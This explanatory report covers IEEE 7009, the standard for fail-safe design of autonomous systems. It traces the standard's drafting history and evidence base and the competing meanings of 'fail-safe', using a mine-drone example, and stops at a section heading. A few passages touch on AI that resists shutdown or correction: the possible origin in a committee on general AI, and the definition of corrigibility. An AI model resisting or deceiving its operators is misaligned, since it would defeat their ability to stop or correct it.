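# IEEE 7009: the standard for fail-safe design of autonomous systems, and what it offers for AI shutdown

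## What IEEE 7009 is and the safety terms it uses

IEEE 7009-2024 is a voluntary engineering standard for mechanisms that keep autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, such as drones and driverless vehicles, from causing harm when they fail. Its full title is *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that also writes technical standards, published it on 5 July 2024. The document is about 45 pages long and is free through IEEE's GET programme, which covers the organisation's standards on AI ethics and governance. IEEE's Reliability Society was the lead sponsor and its Computer Society the joint sponsor.

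A fail-safe is, roughly, a provision that brings a failing system to a condition of acceptable risk, though standards differ over the exact wording. In its catalogue, IEEE (2024) describes IEEE 7009 as a "practical, technical baseline" of methods and tools for developing, implementing and using fail-safes, intended for developers, users and regulators. Ken Wallace, who chairs the working group that wrote the standard, calls it a "requirement-based framework" in his introduction to the literature behind it, also titled *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*. Engineers can follow the methods as they work, and outsiders can check a finished design against the requirements.

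IEEE's *P7009* (2017), the form that proposed the project, raises the concern that systems may keep operating after a malfunction and harm users, society or the environment. For example, a drone with a faulty position estimate may keep flying and plan each manoeuvre from the wrong position. The form calls for technical criteria that developers, installers and operators could use to end a compromised operation "in a safe and consistent manner".

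### How IEEE makes a standard

An IEEE standard starts with a project authorisation request, a form on which the proposers state the title, scope, need, stakeholders and timetable. For P7009 (the P stands for project), they estimated about 30 active participants and stated that no other standard or project had a similar scope. IEEE's standards board approved the request on 15 June 2017.

A working group of volunteers then writes the draft. According to Wallace, the P7009 group is open to any interested party. When the group considers the draft ready, it sends the draft to a ballot. P7009's ballot ran from November 2023 to March 2024 and was an individual ballot, in which people vote in their own right rather than as company delegates. After the ballot, a review committee known as RevCom advises the standards board. The May 2024 recommendations published by IEEE SA (2024), the institute's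 standards association, show that the committee supported Draft 1.1 of P7009. They include a count for every split vote and none for P7009, so the committee was unanimous. The board approved the standard on 20 May 2024, nearly seven years after it had authorised the project.

IEEE moves a standard to an inactive list after ten years unless it has been revised, so without a revision IEEE 7009 can stay active until 2034 at the latest. A new ballot can also withdraw a standard earlier. The same working group has a second project, P7009.1, which the board authorised on 12 November 2024. This follow-on, titled *Standard for Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, is meant to cover interventions when a system already in operation behaves anomalously.

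This procedure shows that the people who chose to take part accepted the text and that two further bodies approved it. It does not test the methods in the text. For example, crash data would be needed to show whether a drone that follows IEEE 7009 crashes less often than one that does not.

### What "voluntary" means for a developer

Regulation, certification and standards are easily confused, but only regulation is binding by itself. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) defines regulation as the rules, policies and laws that an acknowledged authority sets for safe design and operation. It defines certification as an independent body's finding that a system complies with regulation, and a standard as a document, usually written by a panel of experts, that offers guidance on how to prove compliance.

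A drone maker may follow all, part or none of IEEE 7009, and IEEE cannot penalise any of these choices. An obligation has to come from elsewhere. An aviation authority might accept the standard as one way to show that a drone comes down safely, or a mine operator might write it into a purchase contract. Publishing the standard does not guarantee that either will happen. Fisher and colleagues note that there is a vast array of standards, many of which regulators never use. Four years before IEEE 7009 appeared, they also found that most existing standards contained little or nothing about autonomy and uncertainty, which is roughly the gap the P7009 group was trying to fill.

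### The 7000 series

IEEE 7009 belongs to a series of projects, numbered from P7000 upwards, that grew out of IEEE's Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems. *Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2022), written by members of the P7009 working group, says that IEEE launched the initiative in 2016 in response to the spread of increasingly autonomous systems. It describes the series as a cornerstone of the initiative.

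IEEE 7009, on fail-safe design, is unusual in the IEEE 7000 series. IEEE 7000 sets out a process for building ethical concerns into a system's design, starting with the first discussions with the people it will affect. According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), IEEE 7001 describes measurable, testable levels of transparency for each of five stakeholder groups, so that an assessor can determine how far a system complies. P7014, sponsored by IEEE's Society on Social Implications of Technology, covers ethical considerations in systems that emulate empathy. It was on the same list of RevCom recommendations as P7009.

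A team using IEEE 7000 to design an inspection drone would ask early on whose interests the drone affects. IEEE 7001 would affect how much an accident investigator can learn about why the drone turned left. IEEE 7009 concerns whether the drone comes down without hurting anyone after something goes wrong. Engineers have long worked on that question, so it fits that a society of reliability engineers sponsored the project, even though it grew out of an initiative on ethics.

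### The documents behind this account

This account of IEEE 7009 is based on related documents rather than the standard's full text, which is free to read. The sources are IEEE's catalogue and library records, the 2017 request, the RevCom recommendations, the abstract of the working group's conference paper, the entry for P7009.1, and Wallace's introduction, which he says is not an official position of IEEE. General safety practice described below or in later sections should therefore not be taken as a clause of IEEE 7009.

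The library record for the standard lists index terms that include acceptable, unacceptable and residual risk, hazardous situations, failure events, anomalous behaviour and responsible stakeholder (IEEE, 2024). The list does not show how the standard defines them. *Challenges of Reliability Assessment and Enhancement in Autonomous Systems* (2019) describes the terminology of any standard as a reflection of the context in which it was written, liable to change meaning within the standard's lifetime. The definitions below follow common usage among safety engineers.

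### The vocabulary, with one drone

Fisher and colleagues count a system as autonomous if it can make its own decisions and act on them without human supervision and control. A robot that a person steers entirely by remote control is not autonomous. It becomes semi-autonomous if it has a control unit that chooses its own moves, and there is no sharp line between semi-autonomy and full autonomy. They grade the range in seven steps, and the important difference for fail-safe design is who has to act when something breaks. Under partial autonomy, the operator must watch the system and be ready to intervene at once. Under conditional autonomy, the operator may look away but must respond when the system requests it. Under high autonomy, the operator may leave the system alone in stated circumstances, so the system has to handle its own failures.

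The example for the rest of this section is a drone that inspects tunnels in an underground mine. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a report on a 2024 research workshop, describes a project named ASUMI on the safety of such drones. Satellite navigation does not work in a mine, and the project focused on getting the drone to retrace its path and land safely after a failure such as a lost signal. In our example, the drone works out its position from radio beacons on the tunnel walls, and these beacons can fail.

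A *fault* is the cause of a problem, such as a corroded connector in the drone's radio receiver. An *error* is the incorrect condition that the fault produces inside the system, such as a stored position that is two metres off. A *failure* is the event in which the system stops doing what it should, as when the drone leaves its planned path and heads for the wall. A fault does not always lead to a failure. The corroded connector may do nothing for months, or a camera may correct the stored position before the drone strays. A failure in one component can also be a fault in a larger system, as when the failure of one beacon is a fault for the drone.

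An error can affect the drone's behaviour without triggering a warning. The software can detect when the receiver stops sending data, but it may not detect the error when the receiver sends plausible but wrong positions. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) addresses this second kind of failure in AI components. It proposes a simpler, separate monitor that checks the component's output against formal specifications.

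A fault also doesn't have to be a broken part. In their conference paper on P7009, Farrell and colleagues list three sources of failure in autonomous systems: natural stresses from the operating environment, component wear, and the system's inadequate models of its environment. For example, if a miner hangs a ventilation duct across a tunnel that is clear on the drone's map, the drone may fly into it with every component working to specification. People can easily disagree about where the fault lies in such a case, which is one reason for the looser term *anomalous behaviour*. It covers any departure from what is expected or specified, whether or not anyone has found a faulty part.

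A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, and *harm* is the injury or damage itself. In the ASUMI project, the hazards included flying too close to surfaces, colliding with mine infrastructure and, at worst, starting a fire or an explosion. Hazards and failures can occur separately. Rotors spinning near a person's face are a hazard even on a drone that works perfectly, whereas a camera that stops recording is a failure that spoils the inspection but endangers nobody. The 2017 request for P7009 included disadvantage to users and damage to society and the environment as forms of harm, which goes beyond the physical injuries that a mine's safety officer has in mind.

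*Risk* combines how bad a harm would be with how likely it is. In the workshop report, Farrell and colleagues use the simplest version, the severity of a potential failure multiplied by its probability. In an invented example, the drone loses its beacons once in 200 flights, and one loss in 50 ends with the drone striking a miner. The probability of that harm is 1/200 × 1/50, or one in 10,000 flights. A fail-safe that prevents nine in ten of those strikes lowers the probability to one in 100,000, and the risk that remains is the *residual risk*. Guards around the rotors would reduce the severity of a strike but not its probability.

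Multiplication can give a rare explosion and a frequent scrape the same risk score, though hardly anyone regards them as equally tolerable, so someone still has to judge whether a risk is acceptable and answer for that judgement. Actual figures are also scarce. A sub-group at the workshop rated the case studies from 0 to 5 on ten characteristics and gave every case study a 4 or 5 for risk. The report describes these ratings as subjective.

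The figure of nine in ten also holds only if whatever disabled the beacons left the fail-safe intact. If the drone's return-to-home routine steers by the same beacons, one event disables both. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, and it can make a seemingly good protection useless in the situation it exists for. The ASUMI team analyzed dependent failures for this kind of reason.

A *safe state* is a condition in which the risk of harm is acceptable. Many machines can reach one by switching off. The workshop report uses the term *passive safety* for systems that remain safe if they perform no actions. A drone in the air lacks passive safety because it falls if it does nothing. It can hover only until its battery runs out, and landing on the spot may put it in the path of a truck. The mine drone's safe state is therefore something like "on the ground at the starting point, rotors stopped".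 To reach it, the drone must fly competently for several minutes just after losing some of its capabilities.

That makes a fail-safe for an autonomous system harder to build than a fuse or a circuit breaker, and there is still little evidence that anyone has mastered it. ASUMI tested its approach in a laboratory and in simulated mines, and the workshop report lists getting stronger evidence from harsh underground conditions as an open problem. The report also describes a French Army challenge in which human operators work with robots in the field. There, too, it is an open question whether anyone can guarantee, and how firmly, that a robot will backtrack by itself when communication drops, or stop and warn its operator when it can no longer navigate.

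## From the 2017 proposal to the 2024 standard

IEEE's standards board authorised P7009 in June 2017. The proposal, IEEE's *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2017), gave December 2018 as the expected date for opening the first ballot and October 2019 for sending the finished draft to RevCom. But the ballot opened in November 2023, and the board approved the standard on 20 May 2024, four years and seven months after the planned submission.

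Almost all of P7009's delay came before the ballot, while the group was still preparing the draft. The proposers allowed 18 months between authorisation and the ballot, but the group took 77. The last stage went faster than planned. The form allowed ten months from the start of the ballot to submission to RevCom, but the board approved the standard about six months after the ballot opened.

### Extensions and a change of chair

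P7009 took 83 months from authorisation to board approval. The IEEE P1076 Working Group's *Operating Procedures*, which apply to a different IEEE project, set a normal limit of 48 months. P7009's original authorisation ran out on 31 December 2021, and IEEE working groups that need longer have to ask for an extension.

P7009 must have had at least two extensions. The later one appears in the minutes of the board's meeting on 21 September 2023 (IEEE SA, 2023) as a recommendation to extend the project to 31 December 2024. The minutes contain no reason for it. The request was one of more than 40 on the consent agenda, a list of routine items that the board approves together. The timing suggests that the group needed the extension because its ballot was two months away and would run into the new year. That would not explain why the project had already taken six years.

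An earlier extension must have covered the period after 2021, but the board did not grant it in September 2021. *22-Sep_2021 IEEE-SA NesCom Recommendations* (Jeong and Nam, 2021) lists the extensions recommended for that meeting, including P7002, on data privacy, and P7003, on algorithmic bias, but not P7009.

On 23 September 2021 IEEE SA (2021) approved two other standards in the 7000 series, IEEE 7005 on how employers handle workers' data and IEEE 7007 on a shared vocabulary for ethically driven robots. On 9 November that year, IEEE SA (2021) withdrew P7006, on AI agents that manage personal data. Like P7009, four other projects in the series ran late. P7003, P7004, P7012 and P7014 were still unfinished in September 2023, and the minutes list extension requests for them too.

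The group also changed chairs. The 2017 form lists Danit Gal, with no vice-chair, and IEEE's page for the published standard lists Ken Wallace. Neither record gives a date or reason for the change. A new chair can slow a volunteer group down, but Gal was still contributing in 2021, when she and Wallace were two of the eight co-authors on the group's conference paper.

That paper offers the best clue to what the group was struggling with. Two years after the planned completion date, Farrell and colleagues were still describing "issues under discussion". They worked through two use cases, one from a heavily regulated sector and one from a lightly regulated one. It is awkward to write a single standard for both, because a developer in the first already has detailed safety rules and needs a standard compatible with them, while a developer in the second may have little other guidance. Farrell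 and colleagues also came from varied institutions. They list universities in Ireland, England and South Africa, a US national laboratory, the firm Vega Systems, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge research centre that studies the long-term effects of AI.

There is no public sign of a serious dispute. RevCom's recommendation was unanimous, but its vote count would not show disagreements among the drafters. The main cause of the delay is undocumented.

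### Whether the idea came from the committee on general AI

The 7000 series grew out of IEEE's Global Initiative, which had a committee on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. If P7009 began in that committee, the project would have started from a worry about AI systems that people cannot easily stop, and only later become a standard for drones and vehicles.

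The 2017 form does not settle this. It does not mention general AI, and it names the sponsoring societies but no originating committee. The submitter's email address belongs to John Havens, the initiative's executive director, which ties the proposal to the initiative. But Havens would have been a natural person to submit a project from any of its committees.

The statement of need is also ambiguous. Its phrase "an intended or unintended malfunction" could have come from someone worried about an AI system that works against its operators, or from a reliability engineer thinking about sabotage. The proposal plausibly originated in the committee on general AI, but this is unconfirmed.

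### The sentence missing from the published scope

The scope in IEEE's 2017 form has three sentences. The first describes a baseline of methods and tools for fail-safe mechanisms, and the last describes whom the standard is for. The published scope, as shown in IEEE's library record, keeps both almost word for word but omits the middle sentence. That sentence committed the group to explaining how to test and certify fail-safe performance "on a scale from weak to strong", and how to improve a system that performed badly.

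The difference would matter to a mine operator buying the inspection drone from the previous section. Under the 2017 scope, an assessor might have graded the drone's return-and-land routine, giving a low grade to a drone that simply cuts its rotors and a high one to a drone that lands safely after losing any single sensor. The operator could then have compared two models, and the maker of the weaker one would have had guidance on how to improve it. The published scope includes no such grades, so a manufacturer could not cite it to support an advertised "strong" rating under IEEE 7009.

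IEEE 7009 may still cover testing, since a scope statement is only a short summary and the 2017 version introduced its list as "not limited to" the items named. The group may have kept test procedures in the body of the standard and dropped only the scale, or only the part about certification. Wallace's phrase "requirement-based framework" fits a text in which a design either meets each requirement or does not, with no ranking between designs. But one phrase in an introduction is weak evidence, and anyone who needs the answer can check the standard itself.

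The omission also doesn't reveal why the sentence went. There are at least three possibilities:

- The group may have found that one scale could not cover sectors as different as its two use cases.
- It may have decided that certification, which falls to independent bodies, was no job for a standard.
- Somebody may simply have shortened the text.

The first explanation would be the most interesting, because it would mean that engineers tried to find a way to compare fail-safe strength across systems and gave up, but nothing in the public record favours it over the others. A general objection to scales within the series is less likely, since IEEE 7001 sets out measurable levels of transparency.

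The date of the change is also unclear. IEEE lets a group request a modified authorisation, and the September 2023 minutes from IEEE SA include such a request for P7003. For P7009, they include only the request for more time. The P7009 group may have changed its authorised scope at another meeting, or narrowed the scope while drafting without a formal request.

Some catalogues still give the 2017 scope, with the weak-to-strong scale. One is StandICT, a European database of technology standards, in its entry for IEEE's *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*. Another is AI Standards Hub (2024), a British catalogue, even though its entry under the same title is marked as published on 5 July 2024 and was last updated in January 2025. A regulator who relied on either entry would expect certification procedures that the published scope no longer includes.

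### How the group compiled its evidence base

While developing the standard, the group kept a list of published sources, which Wallace released as the *7009X Evidence Base* (2024) on 10 August 2024. The approach comes from medicine, where doctors look for systematic evidence behind a treatment instead of relying on habit. This evidence base is a reading list that gives each source's year, title, link, project label and the version in which it first appeared. It has no column connecting sources to clauses of the standard.

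Wallace says he drew the list from a larger collection of literature, originally compiled to help engineers in industry make decisions. The 505 entries in version 2.1 are about a fifth of that collection, so it holds roughly 2,500 sources. A query picks out candidates, and a reviewer decides whether each one belongs on the list. Group members could also search outside the query, which Wallace says was only one starting point.

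The query for IEEE 7009 consists of 40 search terms joined by "or", so a source needs to match only one. Many terms are word stems, such as "anomal", "reliab" and "recover". The paper by Fisher and colleagues on certifying reliable autonomous systems, for example, matches both "reliab" and "autono" in its title. It entered the list in version 1.2. The query also includes common words such as "error", "event" and "risk", so it matches many sources, and the reviewer must have done much of the selecting by judgement.

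| Version | Date | Sources | Projects covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | December 2022 | 263 | IEEE 7009 |
| 1.1 | February 2023 | 295 | IEEE 7009 |
| 1.2 | May 2023 | 303 | IEEE 7009 |
| 1.3 | June 2023 | 322 | IEEE 7009 |
| 2.0 | July 2024 | 467 | IEEE 7009 and its extension |
| 2.1 | August 2024 | 505 | IEEE 7009 and its extension |

The growth from 263 to 505 sources overstates how much literature supported the standard. Versions 2.0 and 2.1 also include sources for the extension, P7009.1, whose label appears on about a fifth of the titles in version 2.1. The extension's query uses terms from accident investigation, such as "near miss" and "root cause analysis", which explains why a list compiled for autonomous systems contains so many reviews of patient safety in hospitals. When the ballot opened in November 2023, the latest version had 322 sources.

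The total also includes at least five duplicates, such as a survey of resilience in networks of connected devices that appears under both 2021 and 2022.

Version 1.0 of the list dates from more than five years after the project began. Wallace explains that he formalised the list so that the group could review its drafts before the ballot. Members were already using literature before then, and version 2.1 adds some sources they had in the early years, mainly individual studies. The version history therefore cannot show what the group was reading when it made its first decisions or dropped the weak-to-strong scale.

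### What is on the list

Wallace sorts the sources into five categories adapted from a scheme for medical evidence. Syntheses, which are systematic reviews of other research, make up 365 of the 505 sources (72%). The rest are 70 empirical studies, 44 standards and other reference works, 20 synopses (short summaries), and 6 operational systems.

The standards include all seven parts of IEC 61508, the general standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, and the vocabulary part of ISO 26262, its counterpart for road vehicles. The list also has several accident reports, including those on the Piper Alpha oil platform, the Ariane 5 rocket's first flight and two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. The reviews cover topics such as fault diagnosis, anomaly detection and runtime monitoring. Another review, a well-known joke paper from 2003, looked for randomised trials of parachutes. It found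 none, and its point was that common sense sometimes has to do when a trial would be absurd. Trial evidence that fail-safes work on real aircraft is hard to get for similar reasons.

None of the 505 titles mentions shutdown, alignment, or corrigibility. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, and a corrigible system lets its operators correct it or turn it off without resisting or deceiving them. The closest titles cover subjects such as human values in software engineering, machine ethics, and ways of enforcing rules on an AI system while it runs. The title of one survey on trust between people and autonomous systems begins with "Dave", an allusion to the film computer that refuses its astronaut's orders, but its stated subject is the assurances that systems can offer their users.

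The query is probably not the reason, since a paper on safely interrupting an AI agent would match "safe", and many papers on AI alignment would match "lear" through "learning". Such papers were either missing from Wallace's larger collection or were not selected at the review stage. The preference for systematic reviews may also have counted against them, because a young research field has few reviews. Titles are also a crude test, since a broad review of trustworthy AI may discuss shutdown without mentioning it in the title.

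Wallace warns that a source's inclusion in the list does not imply that it contributed to the standard, directly or indirectly. The entries labelled as belonging to IEEE 7009 include IEEE 7009 itself, which could hardly have served as evidence for its own drafting. Likewise, a source's absence does not show that the group overlooked it. Gal, the first chair, and her successor may well have known the literature on AI shutdown, and the group may have discussed it and set it aside as outside the scope of a standard for failing machines. We cannot tell from the evidence base whether this happened or the group never considered the question.

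## What counts as a fail-safe

Safety engineers use "fail-safe" in two ways, and how far IEEE 7009 is about switching systems off depends on which meaning applies. Some reserve the word for a system that stops doing its job when it fails and is harmless once stopped. Others use it for any system that stays within acceptable risk after a failure, even if it keeps working. The abstract and scope in the library record from IEEE (2024) use the word without defining it and fit either meaning.

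Suppose the mine inspection drone's radio receiver fails in the middle of a tunnel. One design cuts the rotors at once. Another flies back to the starting point by camera and lands. A third also switches to the camera but finishes the inspection before returning, because it can navigate as well by camera as it did by the beacons.

Cutting the rotors is not fail-safe in either sense, because the drone may fall on a miner. Flying home and landing is fail-safe in both, though in the strict sense only once the drone has landed. If the camera really is as good, a drone that finishes its inspection is fail-safe in the broad sense, because the risk to the miners stays acceptable throughout, but not in the strict sense, because it never stopped.

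A mine operator who wrote "the drone must be fail-safe" into a contract could receive either of the last two designs. They differ most if something else breaks, because the drone that carries on has already used its backup and the drone on the ground no longer needs one.

### Definitions in other safety standards

The main functional-safety standards define a *safe state* in terms of risk, so a system need not stop to be in one. ISO 26262, for road vehicles, defines it as an operating mode that carries no unreasonable level of risk after a failure. The 2011 edition gave three examples: the intended mode, a degraded mode and the switched-off mode. The more general IEC 61508 defines it as the state of the equipment when safety is achieved, and safety as freedom from unacceptable risk. A note adds that some safe states last only as long as something keeps controlling the equipment, which would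 apply to a hovering drone.

The meaning of "fail-safe" is less settled. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte and colleagues, 2021) reports that publications on automated driving widely use the term and related terms without defining them, and that car safety standards mostly do the same. NASA's safety glossary defines a fail-safe system as one that can suffer a failure and still safely terminate *or control* the operation, which covers both meanings.

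IEEE had noticed the wider problem before it published IEEE 7009. In January 2023, its Functional Safety Standards Committee issued a white paper on terminology, which reports that many terms have several definitions, some specific to one field, and that engineers often assume everyone shares theirs (IEEE, 2023). An engineer who applies one field's definition in another may therefore misunderstand a requirement. The committee chose a single meaning for each term in a subset, for use in its own future standards, and asked the writers of any standard that departs from one to mark the change and report it. But two other committees sponsored P7009, so the working group did not have to adopt these meanings, even though the white paper came out ten months before the ballot.

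Definitions also differ on which failures a fail-safe has to handle. In December 2024, the American standards body ASTM opened a work item to change its definition (ASTM, 2024). The current definition considers only "normal and expected" failure modes, and the proposal would make the fail-safe condition independent of the failure mode. ASTM also notes that its definition differs from the one in EN 13814, the European standard for amusement rides, which makes the two harder to align.

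The bar that holds passengers in a roller-coaster seat satisfies a definition limited to expected failures if it stays locked when the power goes off. Under a definition that covers every failure mode, it would also have to stay locked when a bolt shears or when the control software wrongly sends the command to open. That guarantee would be better for passengers, but no mechanism survives every conceivable failure, so in practice someone still has to decide which ones to consider. The decision is harder for a drone with a learned vision system, because its designers have less idea which failures to expect.

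Whether a failure is dangerous also depends on what the part is for. The entry *Random Failure* in the IADC Lexicon, a glossary for the drilling industry, reproduces a note from ISO/TR 12489, a report on the reliability of safety systems. According to the note, a component's failure modes become safe or dangerous only once the component is part of a safety system. A valve that sticks open is dangerous if it has to shut off a gas line in an emergency, but harmless if it has to open to release pressure. A manufacturer therefore cannot establish that a valve, a motor or a navigation module is fail-safe by testing it in isolation.

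### The taxonomy of Stolte and colleagues

The taxonomy by Stolte and colleagues is on the P7009 group's reading list, and it adopts the strict meaning. It builds on the vocabulary of ISO 26262 and on systems engineering, and sorts systems by four criteria. These work as a series of questions:

1. Does the system have a fault? If not, it is *operational*.
2. If it has a fault, is it still in a safe state? If not, it is *fail-unsafe*.
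3. If it is in a safe state, does it still provide its specified function? If not, it is *fail-safe*.
4. If it does provide the function, does it perform at least as well as its specification requires? If so, it is *fail-operational*. If it performs worse, it is *fail-degraded*.

In this scheme, a fail-safe system has stopped performing its function and moved to a defined condition where it poses no unreasonable risk. The drone that lands is fail-safe, and the one that finishes its inspection is fail-operational. Engineers who use the broad meaning would call both drones fail-safe and treat fail-operational as a special case.

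The taxonomy also disagrees with established usage elsewhere. Hermann Kopetz, a computer scientist whose definitions Stolte and colleagues compare with their own, calls a system fail-operational if it has no safe state available and so maintains a minimum level of service after a failure. An aircraft that can still be flown home with sluggish controls fits his definition, but it would be fail-degraded under the taxonomy because its performance has fallen below the specification.

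Engineers can apply the questions to a part, a system or a whole vehicle, and the answers can differ. Stolte and colleagues try the scheme on a steer-by-wire system, in which electric motors turn the wheels and no shaft connects them to the steering wheel. Suppose such a system has two motors, each strong enough to steer alone. If one develops a fault and switches itself off, that motor is fail-safe, because it no longer pulls the wheels the wrong way. The steering as a whole is fail-operational, because the car still steers as specified. If the remaining motor could turn the wheels only slowly, the steering would be fail-degraded. Unless the speaker says which level is meant, "fail-safe steering" could describe motors that fail safely in a steering system that does not.

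The taxonomy has two limits outside the car industry. Somebody has to decide which risks are unreasonable, and the answer can change within minutes. For example, steering that turns slowly may be acceptable in a car park but not on a mountain road. Somebody also has to specify normal performance, which is easier for a steering motor (a given torque within a given time) than for software that decides whether a shape in the tunnel is a person. Even so, the taxonomy's questions make people state what has failed, which function they mean and whether it continues, none of which a buyer can learn from a bare claim that something is "fail-safe".

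### Four cases

All four systems below are fail-safe in the broad sense, as long as the protection works. The taxonomy separates them.

| System | Failure | Response | Class in the taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway signal | The signal's control circuit loses current | The signal turns red and trains stop | Fail-safe |
| Lift brake | The power fails | Springs clamp the brake and hold the car | Fail-safe (the lift as a whole) |
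| Aircraft flight control | One of several computers fails | The others keep full control | Fail-operational |
| Driverless car on a motorway | The main driving system fails | A backup brings the car to the roadside and stops it | Fail-degraded while moving, then fail-safe |

The railway signal is the classic example. In a common design, a current runs through the rails and holds a relay closed, and the signal can show green only while the relay is closed. A train on that stretch of track diverts the current, the relay opens and the signal turns red. A broken wire or a dead power supply has the same effect, so the most likely failures all stop the trains.

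The design protects against lost current but not against unwanted current. Near Clapham Junction in London in 1988, a loose wire left over from rewiring work fed current to a relay that should have opened. A signal failed to turn red behind a stationary train, and another train ran into it, killing 35 people. The signalling followed a fail-safe principle that did not cover this failure mode. A mode-independent definition, like the one proposed at ASTM, is meant to close that gap, although it cannot prevent careless wiring.

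Springs press a lift's brake shut and an electromagnet holds it open, so a power cut makes the brake grip. The lift as a whole stops carrying people, which makes it fail-safe, but the brake itself is still doing its job of holding the car. This design doesn't protect against a fault in the brake, such as a cracked spring, so makers fit duplicate parts that allow one working set to stop the car. The stopped lift is also safe only for a limited time, because a passenger having a heart attack could not wait an hour for rescue, even though most passengers could.

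An aircraft in flight cannot reach a safe state by ceasing to control itself, so its flight controls cannot be fail-safe in the taxonomy's sense until it is on the ground. Yet the word is common in aviation. A 1988 advisory circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration, AC 25.1309-1A, sets out a "fail-safe design concept" for airliners. Designers following it assume that any single part may fail on any flight, however unlikely, and make sure that such a failure does not prevent continued safe flight and landing. The circular uses "fail-safe" for an aircraft that keeps flying, while Stolte and colleagues use it for a system that has stopped. The P7009 group had both documents on its list, so it had reason to know that the word in its standard's title was ambiguous.

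Stolte and colleagues examine Safe Halt, a function that brings a driverless car to a stop when it can no longer drive normally. A car that simply stopped in the middle lane would have ceased its function, but it would be fail-unsafe because of the traffic behind it. The backup therefore has to keep steering and braking competently until the car is off the road. Until then the car is fail-degraded, because it is still driving but with less ability than normal. It becomes fail-safe once it has parked. If the motorway has no hard shoulder, the car may have to drive several kilometres in this condition, so the backup needs to do much more than brake.

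A car or a mine drone will often operate in a degraded mode before it stops. In the strict sense, "fail-safe" applies only to the stop, and most of the engineering goes into the degraded operation before it.

### The working group's 2021 paper

In their conference paper on P7009, Farrell and colleagues describe the aim as developing mechanisms to "cope with failures" in complex systems whose surroundings change unpredictably. Coping can involve more than stopping, so a definition of "fail-safe" that required the system to cease its function would exclude some mechanisms that such a programme would probably study. The paper's abstract mentions open issues but does not name them, so it does not establish that the group disagreed about the word "fail-safe".

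One source of failure in the paper, a system's inadequate model of its environment, makes it unclear what counts as a fault. The first step in the taxonomy is to decide whether the system has a fault. An engineer who looks only for broken parts would find none in the drone that hits a ventilation duct missing from its map, and would classify it as operational just before it crashed.

The car industry uses ISO 26262 for hazards from malfunctions and ISO 21448 for hazards from functions that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation. If IEEE 7009 follows the 2021 paper, it has to cover both, and its definition of failure must include a working drone with a bad map. The paper's heavily regulated use case would make this harder, since that sector probably has its own vocabulary.

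### Whether the 2017 proposal was narrower

The statement of need in the 2017 form suggests the strict meaning. IEEE describes the danger as systems that "remain operational after an intended or unintended malfunction", and the remedy as clear criteria to "terminate unsuccessful or compromised operations". The proposers evidently had in mind a machine that ought to stop and does not. The first phrase also covers a fault-tolerant airliner, which is designed to keep operating after a malfunction, but IEEE says only that such systems *can* cause harm, so the proposers need not have objected to airliners.

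That picture leaves out machines that cause harm by stopping. A delivery robot that shuts down on a level crossing is no longer operational, but it is still in the path of a train. An IEEE announcement of new projects, which IP-Watch (2017) carried that November, begins its description of P7009 with the broader term "malfunctioning" systems, which would include the robot.

"Terminate" may also be less restrictive than it sounds, because the form applies it to *operations*, not to the system itself. The mine drone terminates its inspection when it turns back, while its motors, camera and navigation keep running until it lands. On this reading, the 2017 wording covers both a power switch and a controlled return, but it still gives little support for calling a drone fail-safe if it carries on with the job.

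Although the proposal is narrower than a test of acceptable risk about what should happen after a failure, it is wider about what should trigger the response. An "unsuccessful" operation may be safe, as when the drone comes back with blurred pictures. An "intended" malfunction presumably includes sabotage, which the car industry leaves to a separate cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434.

There are several signs that the group later came to think in terms of risk:

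- Several of the index terms in IEEE's library record concern risk, and none refers to shutdown or termination. This is weak evidence. Some of the other terms, such as "integrable" and "item information", look like phrases that software extracted, and an index term is not a requirement.
- The query with which the group searched the literature is better evidence, because Wallace says it evolved over several years through the group's deliberations. Five of its 40 terms concern whether a risk is acceptable or tolerable, including "ALARP", short for "as low as reasonably practicable". None is a form of "terminate", "stop" or "shut down".
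- The same group's next project, P7009.1, makes risk the explicit goal. IEEE (2024) gives its aim as helping systems in operation "preserve freedom from unacceptable risk of harm", which is close to the definition of safety in IEC 61508.

These signs make the broad meaning more likely for IEEE 7009, though only the standard's own definition can confirm it. The definition matters for the drone that loses its receiver and finishes the inspection by camera. If "fail-safe" means stopping, the drone's maker has to add a rule that ends the flight. If it means acceptable risk, the maker may leave the drone flying but has to show that the camera is good enough and that someone has considered what happens if the camera fails too.

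## Detecting anomalous behaviour and intervening

A fail-safe has to detect a problem before it can respond. The mine drone's routine for flying home by camera is useless if nothing triggers it when the beacons start sending wrong positions. The alarm has to come early enough to leave time for a response, but a monitor that reacts to every odd reading will constantly interrupt the drone. Much of the work in designing a monitor is balancing speed against false alarms.

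IEEE 7009 appears to cover detection, since its index terms in the IEEE library record include "anomalous behavior", "behavioral anomalies" and "onset of behavior". The abstract and scope do not set a maximum detection time or an acceptable rate of false alarms, so the methods below come from general engineering practice.

### What a monitor watches

The sources of failure that Farrell and colleagues list in their conference paper each need a different kind of monitoring. The drone can monitor component wear by tracking the temperature, current and vibration of its motors. Environmental stress often shows up as poorer data, for example when dust on the lens blurs every camera image.

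An inadequate model of the environment is harder to detect because the components themselves give normal readings. To detect the ventilation duct missing from its map, the drone has to compare the map with its sensor readings.

A monitor can also check the drone's commands before the motors carry them out. In their workshop report, Farrell and colleagues suggest wrapping a high-risk system in a monitor that suppresses dangerous manoeuvres. If the flight software requested a fast turn towards a wall, the monitor would block it. This works even if nobody knows why the software requested the turn, but the monitor needs its own reliable information about where the wall is.

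### Four ways to recognise a departure

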